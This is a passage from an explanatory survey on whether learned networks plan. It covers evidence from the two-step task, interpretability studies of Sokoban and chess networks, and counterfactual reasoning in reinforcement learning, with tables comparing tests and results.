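Akam and colleagues found a different problem with the two-step task. They first simplified it so that planning would earn more rewards. Common transitions now occurred on 80% of trials, and each screen offered a single option. One screen gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%.

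With these changes, however, the model-free learner also produced the planner's pattern, even though its updates did not use the transitions. When it had good evidence about which option was better, it usually chose that option on one trial and again on the next. Choosing the better option makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more frequent, so such trials were often followed by a repeated choice but did not cause it. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

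This correction does not help against model-free learners that define their situation more richly. One of these, the reward-as-cue agent, treats the end of the last trial as a cue. There are four possible cues, because the trial ended on green or yellow, with or without a reward. The agent learns separate cached values for A and B after each cue, and ends up with a fixed rule:

- after a reward on green or no reward on yellow, choose A;
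- after a reward on yellow or no reward on green, choose B.

If the agent chooses A, lands on yellow and wins, it switches to B as a planner would, but out of habit, without predicting where B leads. Analysing longer stretches of behaviour can distinguish this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier trials.

The latent-state agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It keeps a probability that green is currently the better screen, updates it by Bayes' rule after every outcome, and uses a fixed rule to choose A or B based on that probability. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in a very similar way. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the data, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas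 people typically do about 200 trials.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* holds that, to solve the two-step task, an agent must evaluate its first choice using an internal representation of the transitions. The latent-state agent seems to be a counterexample, at least for the simplified task. Its probability is a kind of world model, as Akam and colleagues acknowledge, but that model does not predict which screen will follow an action.

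Akam and colleagues do not think that strategies like this explain most of the human results, because the experimenters had told people how the task worked and 200 trials leave little time to discover such a rule. Animals that train for much longer are more likely to find one. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* therefore uses a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so a fixed rule that bases the next choice on which screen was rewarded stops working. A latent-state agent could still do well if it tracked combinations of rewards and transitions, but it would have much more to learn.

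Conversely, a planner's first choices could look model-free if it chose whole sequences of actions, such as "A, then the left-hand option", and repeated a sequence that was rewarded.

### A recurrent network with the planner's pattern

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used model-free learning to train a recurrent network on many tasks with a shared structure. Such a network carries information from one step to the next in its own activity. After this slow training, the network could adapt quickly to a new task while its weights stayed fixed. In the two-step task, it behaved in the way that researchers usually call model-based.

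The same group's earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), reports that the network's choices followed the planner's pattern, by the standard analysis, in a version of the task that makes planning more useful. *Been There, Done That* (2018) calls this result "remarkable" because the training was purely model-free.

"Model-free" here describes how the weights changed during training, not what the network computes afterwards. The network may have learned where A and B lead and how to evaluate both options. Or it may have learned something like the latent-state strategy, with its activity tracking which screen is currently rewarded. It had the kind of long experience that makes a latent-state strategy likely. The result shows that model-free training can produce the choices a planner would make, but it is much weaker evidence that the network plans.

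### Behavioural signs of planning in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, defended a more generous standard. They ask what we should make of a network that imitates a planning process with near-perfect fidelity, and whether a definition should exclude it just because it lacks an explicit model. They chose to measure planning by its effects, and proposed three signs:

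- Generalisation: a planner can work out an answer for a new situation, whereas a simple function has to predict it from similar cases.
- Data efficiency: the rules of a game can take less experience to learn than the value of every position.
- Use of extra computation: a planner should do better when it has more time to think.

Guez and colleagues tested a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has a stack of *D* memory modules and runs through the stack *N* times before each action, so DRC(3,3) has three modules and three repeats. The modules store their memory in a grid that matches the layout of the board, which suits puzzles where most effects are local. They trained the network by model-free learning and gave it no component for predicting the next state.

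The main test was Sokoban, on a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. I2A, which uses an explicit model to simulate futures, solved 84%, and a network structured like a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. However, a large feedforward network with no memory between moves solved 96%. Either that network also plans within a single pass, or learned heuristics are enough for nearly all of these levels, so success on new levels is weak evidence of planning.

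The networks differed more on harder variations. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% in performance and DRC(1,1), the smallest version, lost 18.5%. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 levels, the gap between success on those levels and on new ones was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). But the larger network also generalised better when it learned by copying an expert's moves. Its efficient use of data may therefore come from its architecture and size rather than from planning.

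Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by making trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The networks kept computing while the board stayed the same. This improved the DRC networks' results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler recurrent network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) later found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium levels without the extra time.

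This is the most informative of the three signs, since a policy that has already finished computing its answer gains nothing from waiting. But any computation that needs several passes would also benefit from waiting, whether or not it compares possible futures. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar objection, that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and goes on to find plans inside a DRC network.

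Guez and colleagues imagine a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Such a network might match the planner on levels like those in its training but act differently once the rules change. If it matched the planner under every change as well, no behavioural test could tell the two apart. Whether to call it a planner would then depend on whether planning means having foresight or producing it in a particular way.

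### What each test can separate

The tests rule out different alternatives to planning, and each leaves at least one in place.

| Test | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation without new attempts | Cached action values from use of the outcome's present value | Planning from a successor representation |
| Changed routes, learned away from the starting point | A successor representation from planning | Planning at the moment of choice from earlier rehearsal |
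| Two-step task with fixed transitions | Simple cached values from planning, if the analysis is corrected | Planning from a latent-state strategy, unless there is a lot of data |
| Two-step task with reversing transitions | A fixed rule based on the rewarded screen from planning | Planning from a strategy that also tracks the transitions |
| New levels and limited training data | Memorised answers from a general method | Planning from good heuristics |
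| Extra computation | An answer that is already complete from one still in progress | Planning from other computations that take several passes |

Timing can narrow the possible explanations further. If news of the swapped corridors arrives just before the turn, a Dyna robot has no time to rehearse, and cached values and stored visits from the junction will not help. Success would then point to planning at the moment of choice, unless the robot had trained on thousands of late messages about corridors and could have learned a direct response to them. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to test it with a kind of change that its training had not covered.

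## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a network plans, so they have also examined networks' internal workings. Most of this work concerns two networks that choose moves without any built-in search: the DRC, which plays Sokoban, and the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The DRC learned by model-free reinforcement learning from its own play, but Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of tree searches, so its training did involve a planner.

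### Decoding a plan and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a trained network. If a probe can predict the network's later moves from that activity, then the activity contains information about those moves, but this is weak evidence of planning. Suppose we record the numbers inside the Q-learning robot as it reaches the junction, and train a probe to predict which corridor it will be in a minute later. The stored values determine the turn and the turn determines the corridor, so the probe would do very well even though the robot never works out where it is going.

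A stronger test is to change the part of the activity that encodes the future move and see whether the present action changes too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains the difference between containing information and using it through the example of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the board state from the network's activity. Altering that activity shifts the predicted moves to fit the altered board, so the predictions depend on the encoded board state.

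A successful intervention isn't enough to show that a network plans. Researchers also need evidence of how the network produced its route. A delivery driver with a printed route will end up somewhere else if we swap the printout, even if the driver never compared two routes.

### Plans on the Sokoban board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a DRC(3,3) agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. The DRC(3,3) has three memory modules, called layers, and runs three times per move, with each run called a tick.

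Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained probes for two concepts:

- agent approach direction: whether the player will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so;
- box push direction: whether the player will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

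Each probe has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes received only the network's 32 activations for a single square and had 160 weights, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the activity of neighbouring squares helped very little, which suggests that the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

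The answers for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows mostly make up connected paths that link particular boxes to particular targets. The map contains mistakes, more in the player's route than in the boxes' routes, but the network almost always corrects them on later moves.

Bush and colleagues then watched the plans form. They made the network wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes predicted the network's eventual behaviour more and more accurately. In purpose-built levels, paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a classical method that works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

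In one of these levels, the network's first plan was to push a box down into a corridor and along it to a nearby target. This route looked short, but the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got behind it to push it further. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. In other levels, it changed which box it would push to which target. Examples like these are the study's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They are suggestive, but a map of arrows doesn't show why the first plan disappeared.

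The interventions tested whether the plans affect behaviour. Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short route and a longer one. The routes were for the player to reach the boxes in one set, and for a box to reach its target in the other. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

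| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, although their success varied greatly between patterns. The probe patterns were much more reliable. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the interventions seem to have changed the plan and not just the next step.

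Among versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans could be decoded more accurately tended to gain more from extra thinking time. This links the internal evidence to one of the behavioural signs of planning.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks plan. They withheld the original results and blocked web access. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 8.33 of them on average. The teams did better at probing than at interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search. This isn't a fully independent replication, because Chung is an author of both papers and the AI models may have been trained on the original paper.

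### How the network builds a path

Probes can detect a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the weights of another DRC of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid covering the board. They found that 59 of these store future moves, and named them path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the player will push a box right from that square.

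To test this, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not simply due to the number of channels.

The network builds its paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and its target is on the fifth, so the solution is to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, this happens:

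1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start the path at both ends, by raising the "box right" channel at squares 1 and 4.
2. Extension kernels lengthen both pieces. A box pushed right from square 1 lands on square 2, so the forward kernel spreads the high value from 1 to 2. The backward kernel spreads it from 4 to 3, and the two pieces meet.
3. If there is a corner, other kernels pass the activity to the channel for a new direction. These have smaller weights, so the network prefers to continue straight when it can.
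4. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the path, which erases its last few steps and allows another path to emerge.
5. If two paths compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a box that could reach its target by going either down then right or right then down. One path normally suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. They also strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

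Changing the path channels directly also controlled the network's next action better than using probes did. Interventions on the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probes of box movement. For the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes using some channels that only correlate with the plan. So even a probe that finds a real plan can include information that the network doesn't use to act.

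The mechanism also helps to answer whether the network evaluates paths using a world model, which the decoded arrows left open. The network drops an unworkable path because negative values spread back along it from an obstacle. This is a form of evaluation, and it relies on a partial world model, since the kernels encode where a push moves a box and prevent pushes into walls. This model is much narrower than MuZero's, which also predicts rewards.

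The evaluation is also cruder than MuZero's. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, so the numbers in the path channels behave a bit like action values. But each move in Sokoban carries a penalty of 0.1 points, which the path channels don't represent. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths without computing their lengths, because the shorter one is the first to connect the box with the target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer path.

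Most of this analysis concerns a single network, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between paths in four other networks they trained separately.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

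Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. From 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network got right but a weaker version of Leela could not solve. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

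Jenner and colleagues tested this with a technique called activation patching. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which it no longer favoured the same move. They then copied the activity for one square from the second run into the first and measured how far the network's confidence in the right move fell.

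Patching the square of the player's following move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move. The average effect for those squares was only 0.55.

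Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels between squares, which happens through the network's attention heads. One head in layer 12 often links the later move's destination to the first move's destination. This link is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that moves later from carrying information out of that piece's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do once it got there.

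A probe could also predict the destination of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Alone, this would be weaker evidence than the patching results, since a forced sequence is fairly predictable from its first move. The patching results show that the information also affects which first move the network prefers. All these figures come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so they provide little evidence of how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

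Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined puzzles with two good continuations that Leela rated about equally likely, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the later move's square in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that the later moves of both influence the choice. Cruz also found weaker signs that the network uses information about moves further ahead, up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

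*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the activity of a newer Leela network into features, such as one that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. For each candidate move, it identifies the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. The sets for the two most likely moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network appears to assess its candidates largely in parallel. But many of the features describe the present position, so this is better evidence that the network assesses alternative moves than that it simulates the positions that would follow them.

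### Finding the right move and not playing it

Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to read off the move that the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the logit lens showed the right move at some intermediate layer but the network's final output was a different move. In each puzzle, the network could find the rest of the solution once it was given the right first move.

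Look-ahead seems to have worked on these puzzles too, but other parts of the network outweighed it. To check whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests. The destination of the later move again mattered far more than most other squares. Cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes predicted the later move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, partly because the right move had less probability to lose.

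The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves preferred at each layer affect factors such as king safety, and found that the late layers favour safer play. When they altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that the network has learned a preference for safe moves that suits most games but sometimes overrides the solution it has computed.

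The steering result is less specific than this suggests. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, but it also caused 129 new failures. The change probably makes the network favour bold moves in general, and such moves are often correct in puzzles. There is more direct evidence of an override in where the failure occurs. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first just before its last processing step.

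Training would not have rewarded the network's wrong moves on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. Leela also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Trying both moves and comparing these ratings, as the utility-based robot does at the junction, would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes.

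Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network assigns that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they suppressed a feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They trace this mistake, too, to an excessive weight on defence.

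### How much of this is planning?

A strict definition of planning has three parts: a model that predicts the outcomes of actions, an evaluation of alternatives, and a choice that depends on the predicted outcomes. The studies provide stronger evidence for some of these parts than for others.

| Study | Predictions | Evaluation of alternatives | Choice by predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Probes decode future pushes and steps | Examples in which an unworkable plan gives way to another | Changing the plan changes the route |
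| Taufeeque and colleagues | Kernels encode where a push moves a box | Blocked paths disappear and rival paths compete | The path that first connects box and target tends to win |
| Jenner and colleagues | The network represents a later move and some of its effects | Not tested | Disturbing the later move weakens the first one |
| Cruz | Weaker signs of moves further ahead | Two continuations affect each other's chances | Shown for some pairs of continuations |
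| Lin and colleagues | Mostly features of the present position | Largely separate processing for each candidate | Defensive features can outweigh a checkmate |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Look-ahead is present in forgotten puzzles | Late layers favour safer candidates | Fails in these puzzles |

The DRC satisfies the definition in a limited form. It predicts the results of pushes and discards paths that don't work before acting on one that reaches a target, so it would be misleading to call it reactive. But it mainly evaluates whether a path works, and it has no general way to compare how much reward different paths would bring.

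The case for Leela's network is less complete. It clearly uses information about later moves in some positions, and it probably weighs more than one continuation. But nobody has shown that it chooses its move by predicting the outcome of each continuation. The forgotten puzzles don't rule out planning, since a human player can also find a winning sacrifice and then play something safer. But they show that finding a look-ahead mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict its moves.

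Both networks keep separate activity for every square of the board, which gives them a natural place to store a future move and researchers an obvious place to look for one. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory, and preliminary probing results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

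## What does counterfactual reasoning add to planning?

The Sokoban and chess networks look ahead to future moves. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, is about what would have happened if a past choice had been different, and a planner may never need to work that out.

### Three levels of causal questions

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which Miehling and colleagues use to grade agents.

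| Level | Typical question | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing one thing suggest about another? | What do robots that turn right usually collect? |
| Intervention | What happens if I do this? | What will this robot collect if it turns right? |
| Counterfactual | What if I had acted differently? | This robot turned left and got nothing. What would it have collected on the right? |

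Pearl writes an association as *P*(*y* | *x*) and an intervention as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means setting *x* instead of only observing it. A counterfactual, *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), is the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

To see how association and intervention differ, suppose we have only the logs of the robot with a power meter, in which both turns always earn a reward of 10. A robot without a meter that relied on these logs would expect 10 from a right turn, but would get 6 on average. Its estimate would be wrong because the power affected both the action and the reward in the logs. Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this an unobserved confounder.

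According to Pearl, answering a question requires information from the question's own level or a higher one. He says AI planners get interventional knowledge by carrying out their actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, as machine learning's example of intervention. A rollout also belongs at the level of intervention, since it sets an action and predicts what follows.

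The cached values of Q-learning also answer interventional questions. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in a footnote to *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that action values concern what would happen, not what would have happened. The planner and the Q-learning robot give the same interventional answers, so Pearl's levels, which classify systems by what they can answer regardless of method, do not separate planners from reactive policies. Miehling and colleagues put an autonomous car at the level of intervention, because it models how steering and braking change its position and speed, and reserve the counterfactual level for humans.

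### What the right turn would have paid

Answering a counterfactual question requires a structural causal model. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018), each variable in such a model is a fixed function of its causes and a random noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other and are the only source of chance in the model. At the junction, the noise is the state of the power supply, and the function is the payoff table, which determines the reward from the turn and that state.

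Suppose the robot turned left and got 0. There are three steps to working out what a right turn would have paid:

1. Infer the noise from what the robot observed. Left pays 0 only when the power is off, so the power was off.
2. Change the action from left to right, leaving the noise as it was.
3. Predict again. With the power off, right pays 10.

The forecast for a right turn is still 6, because it averages over visits with the power on and off. The counterfactual is 10 because it applies to one particular visit and the conditions on that visit.

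Now suppose a separate coin, rather than the power, determines the payoff on the right, with the same odds as before: 5 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The two versions of the junction then have different joint probabilities for the payoffs the two turns would give on the same visit.

| Left would pay | Right would pay | Shared power supply | Separate coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
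| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In both versions, turning left yields 10 on 80% of visits and turning right yields 5 on 80% of visits. But with a separate coin, the shut door on the left is no evidence about the right-hand prize, so the answer to the counterfactual question is 6 instead of 10. The robot could turn each way a million times and still not know which version it is in, because it sees only one outcome per visit.

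An engineer could settle the matter by inspecting the wiring or by sending two robots in opposite directions on the same visit. Medical researchers usually have no such option. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, they cannot rerun the experiment on the people who took the drug to see how those people would have done without it.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the levels in terms of potential outcomes, the results each possible action would have. The two junctions have the same marginal distributions of these outcomes (the odds for each turn considered separately) but different joint distributions.

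The junction illustrates a general result. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, as summarised in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), two models can agree on everything at one level and still disagree at a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes the stronger claim that models in which a lower level determines a higher one have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never be one of them.

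But people don't choose environments at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in a fully deterministic model, the interventional facts determine the counterfactual ones. The rules of Sokoban are deterministic, so a planner with a correct model and a record of the board can simulate a different push to find out what it would have led to. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes language models as another exception, because all three levels take the same form for them, at least when we condition only on the variable that nothing else in the model causes. It adds that the levels still differ in meaning, since a counterfactual is about what might have happened and an observation is about what did.

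### Replaying past experience

Buesing and colleagues used counterfactuals to train policies. Their method, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the situation behind each recorded episode and then simulates different actions in it. Ordinary model-based learning instead simulates what the policy would do in invented situations.

Counterfactual reasoning helps when the model is wrong about how common different situations are. A robot that puts the chance of power at 0.6 instead of 0.8 prefers the wrong turn if it simulates visits from scratch. But suppose it also has records of 100 real visits and can tell from each payoff whether the power was on. If the power was on in 80 of them, replaying both turns on all 100 visits gives the correct values, 8 for left and 6 for right.

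With a perfect model, there would be nothing to correct. The power is on for 80% of visits, when choosing right would earn a reward of 5, and off for the rest, when it would earn 10. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, the same as the ordinary forecast. Buesing and colleagues prove that counterfactual evaluation and ordinary simulation always agree on average if the model is correct.

They tested the method on a version of Sokoban with three boxes, in which each square had a 90% chance of appearing empty at each step, whatever it contained. They gave the algorithm the true rules of movement, so it only had to learn what starting levels look like. Learning this was hard because levels have to be solvable, and those the model generated often were not. However, the model could reliably infer a level from a complete episode of 50 steps. Estimates of how well a policy would do became more accurate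 as the model used more of each episode, and policies trained on inferred levels did better than those trained on generated ones.

The test favoured the method in some ways. The method was given the true rules, and the model that inferred the levels had access to the real board during training. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference could attribute a bad result to the agent's action when the environment caused it, making the alternatives look too good. The problem of the two junctions also did not arise, because the rules were deterministic.

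### An assumption that data cannot check

That problem is central to Oberst and Sontag (2019), *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from records of another, for example before trying a learned treatment policy on patients. Oberst and Sontag wanted to know how individual patients would have fared. They show that when transitions are random, several structural causal models can fit the same completely specified Markov decision process and still give different counterfactuals.

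They therefore add an assumption called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, a different action could have replaced the observed outcome with another only if it multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. This rules out some strange answers. In one of their examples, the alternative action leaves the observed outcome's probability at 0.25 and lowers another outcome's from 0.3 to 0.25. Without the assumption, a model can fit the data and still imply that the outcome that became less likely would have happened instead.

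Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. For a counterfactual, it draws random numbers that fit what happened, keeps them fixed, and changes the probabilities.

The assumption is reasonable but can give the wrong answer. At the junction, the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10. After a left turn that gave 0, the Gumbel-max model implies that a right turn would have given 10 with probability 1 in 21, for an average of about 5.24. The true average is 10 with a shared power supply and 6 with a separate coin. Both versions of the junction satisfy counterfactual stability, so that condition doesn't determine which average is right. Someone who knows the wiring should use that knowledge instead of the Gumbel-max model.

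Oberst and Sontag tried their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They learned a treatment policy from records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was worse. The counterfactual estimate was about as optimistic as the standard estimates, so it did not correct the error.

Counterfactual reasoning did help to find the cause, by picking out cases for a human reviewer to check. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of them and saw that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose, which the model could not observe, was dangerously low.

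### Separating skill from luck

Many reinforcement learning systems adjust a policy directly by making an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than a baseline. The usual baseline is the state value, which is 7 at the junction for a robot that turns left or right with equal probability. If the robot turns left and gets 0, the turn counts as 7 points worse than expected.

But some of that was bad luck. With the power off, a robot choosing at random would average 5, halfway between 0 and 10. Against this baseline, the left turn was 5 points worse than expected. The other 2 points were lost because the power was off.

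Mesnard and colleagues built an algorithm that learns such hindsight baselines without a model of the environment. One network processes the whole episode and summarises whatever helps to predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from that summary, and training penalises the summary for making this prediction easier. If the summary contained the action, subtracting the baseline would remove the action's effect from the return, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the summary is independent of the action, the new baseline does not bias learning, and the difference between return and baseline varies no more than before.

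In one test, the agent can pick up a key that gives no immediate reward. It then collects ten apples and, if it has the key, opens a door for a reward of 1. In the harder version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so their total is either 10 or 100, and this variation almost hides the effect of the key. A standard algorithm needed around 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The new algorithm learned the task quickly and consistently.

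The method did worse than the standard one on a simpler task with very little noise. Its summary was not perfectly independent of the action, so it attributed some of the reward to chance even when the action had decided everything. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that chance here includes the agent's own later actions, because they too are outside its control at the moment of choice.

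Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, apply a related idea to teams. If a team shares one reward, an agent can't easily tell how much it contributed. Their method estimates the return for the actions the team actually took, then subtracts the average estimate over everything one agent might have done while its teammates' actions stay the same:

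*Q*(*s*, **u**) − Σ π(*u*′) *Q*(*s*, (**u**₋, *u*′))

Here **u** is the team's joint action, **u**₋ is the teammates' actions, and *u*′ runs over the agent's own options. In four StarCraft battles, teams trained with this baseline won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the time on average. Teams trained with a baseline that did not hold the teammates' actions fixed won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

This method is only partly counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because it keeps the teammates' actual actions fixed but averages over all other chance events, including those the episode has already revealed. Both algorithms use their baselines only in training. The policy they produce can be completely reactive, so a system that learned from counterfactuals need not compute any when it acts.

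### When an intention carries information

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), a counterfactual does affect the choice itself. The paper's example is a casino with two slot machines. The casino knows that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and it gives worse odds on whichever machine a gambler is drawn to.

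| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

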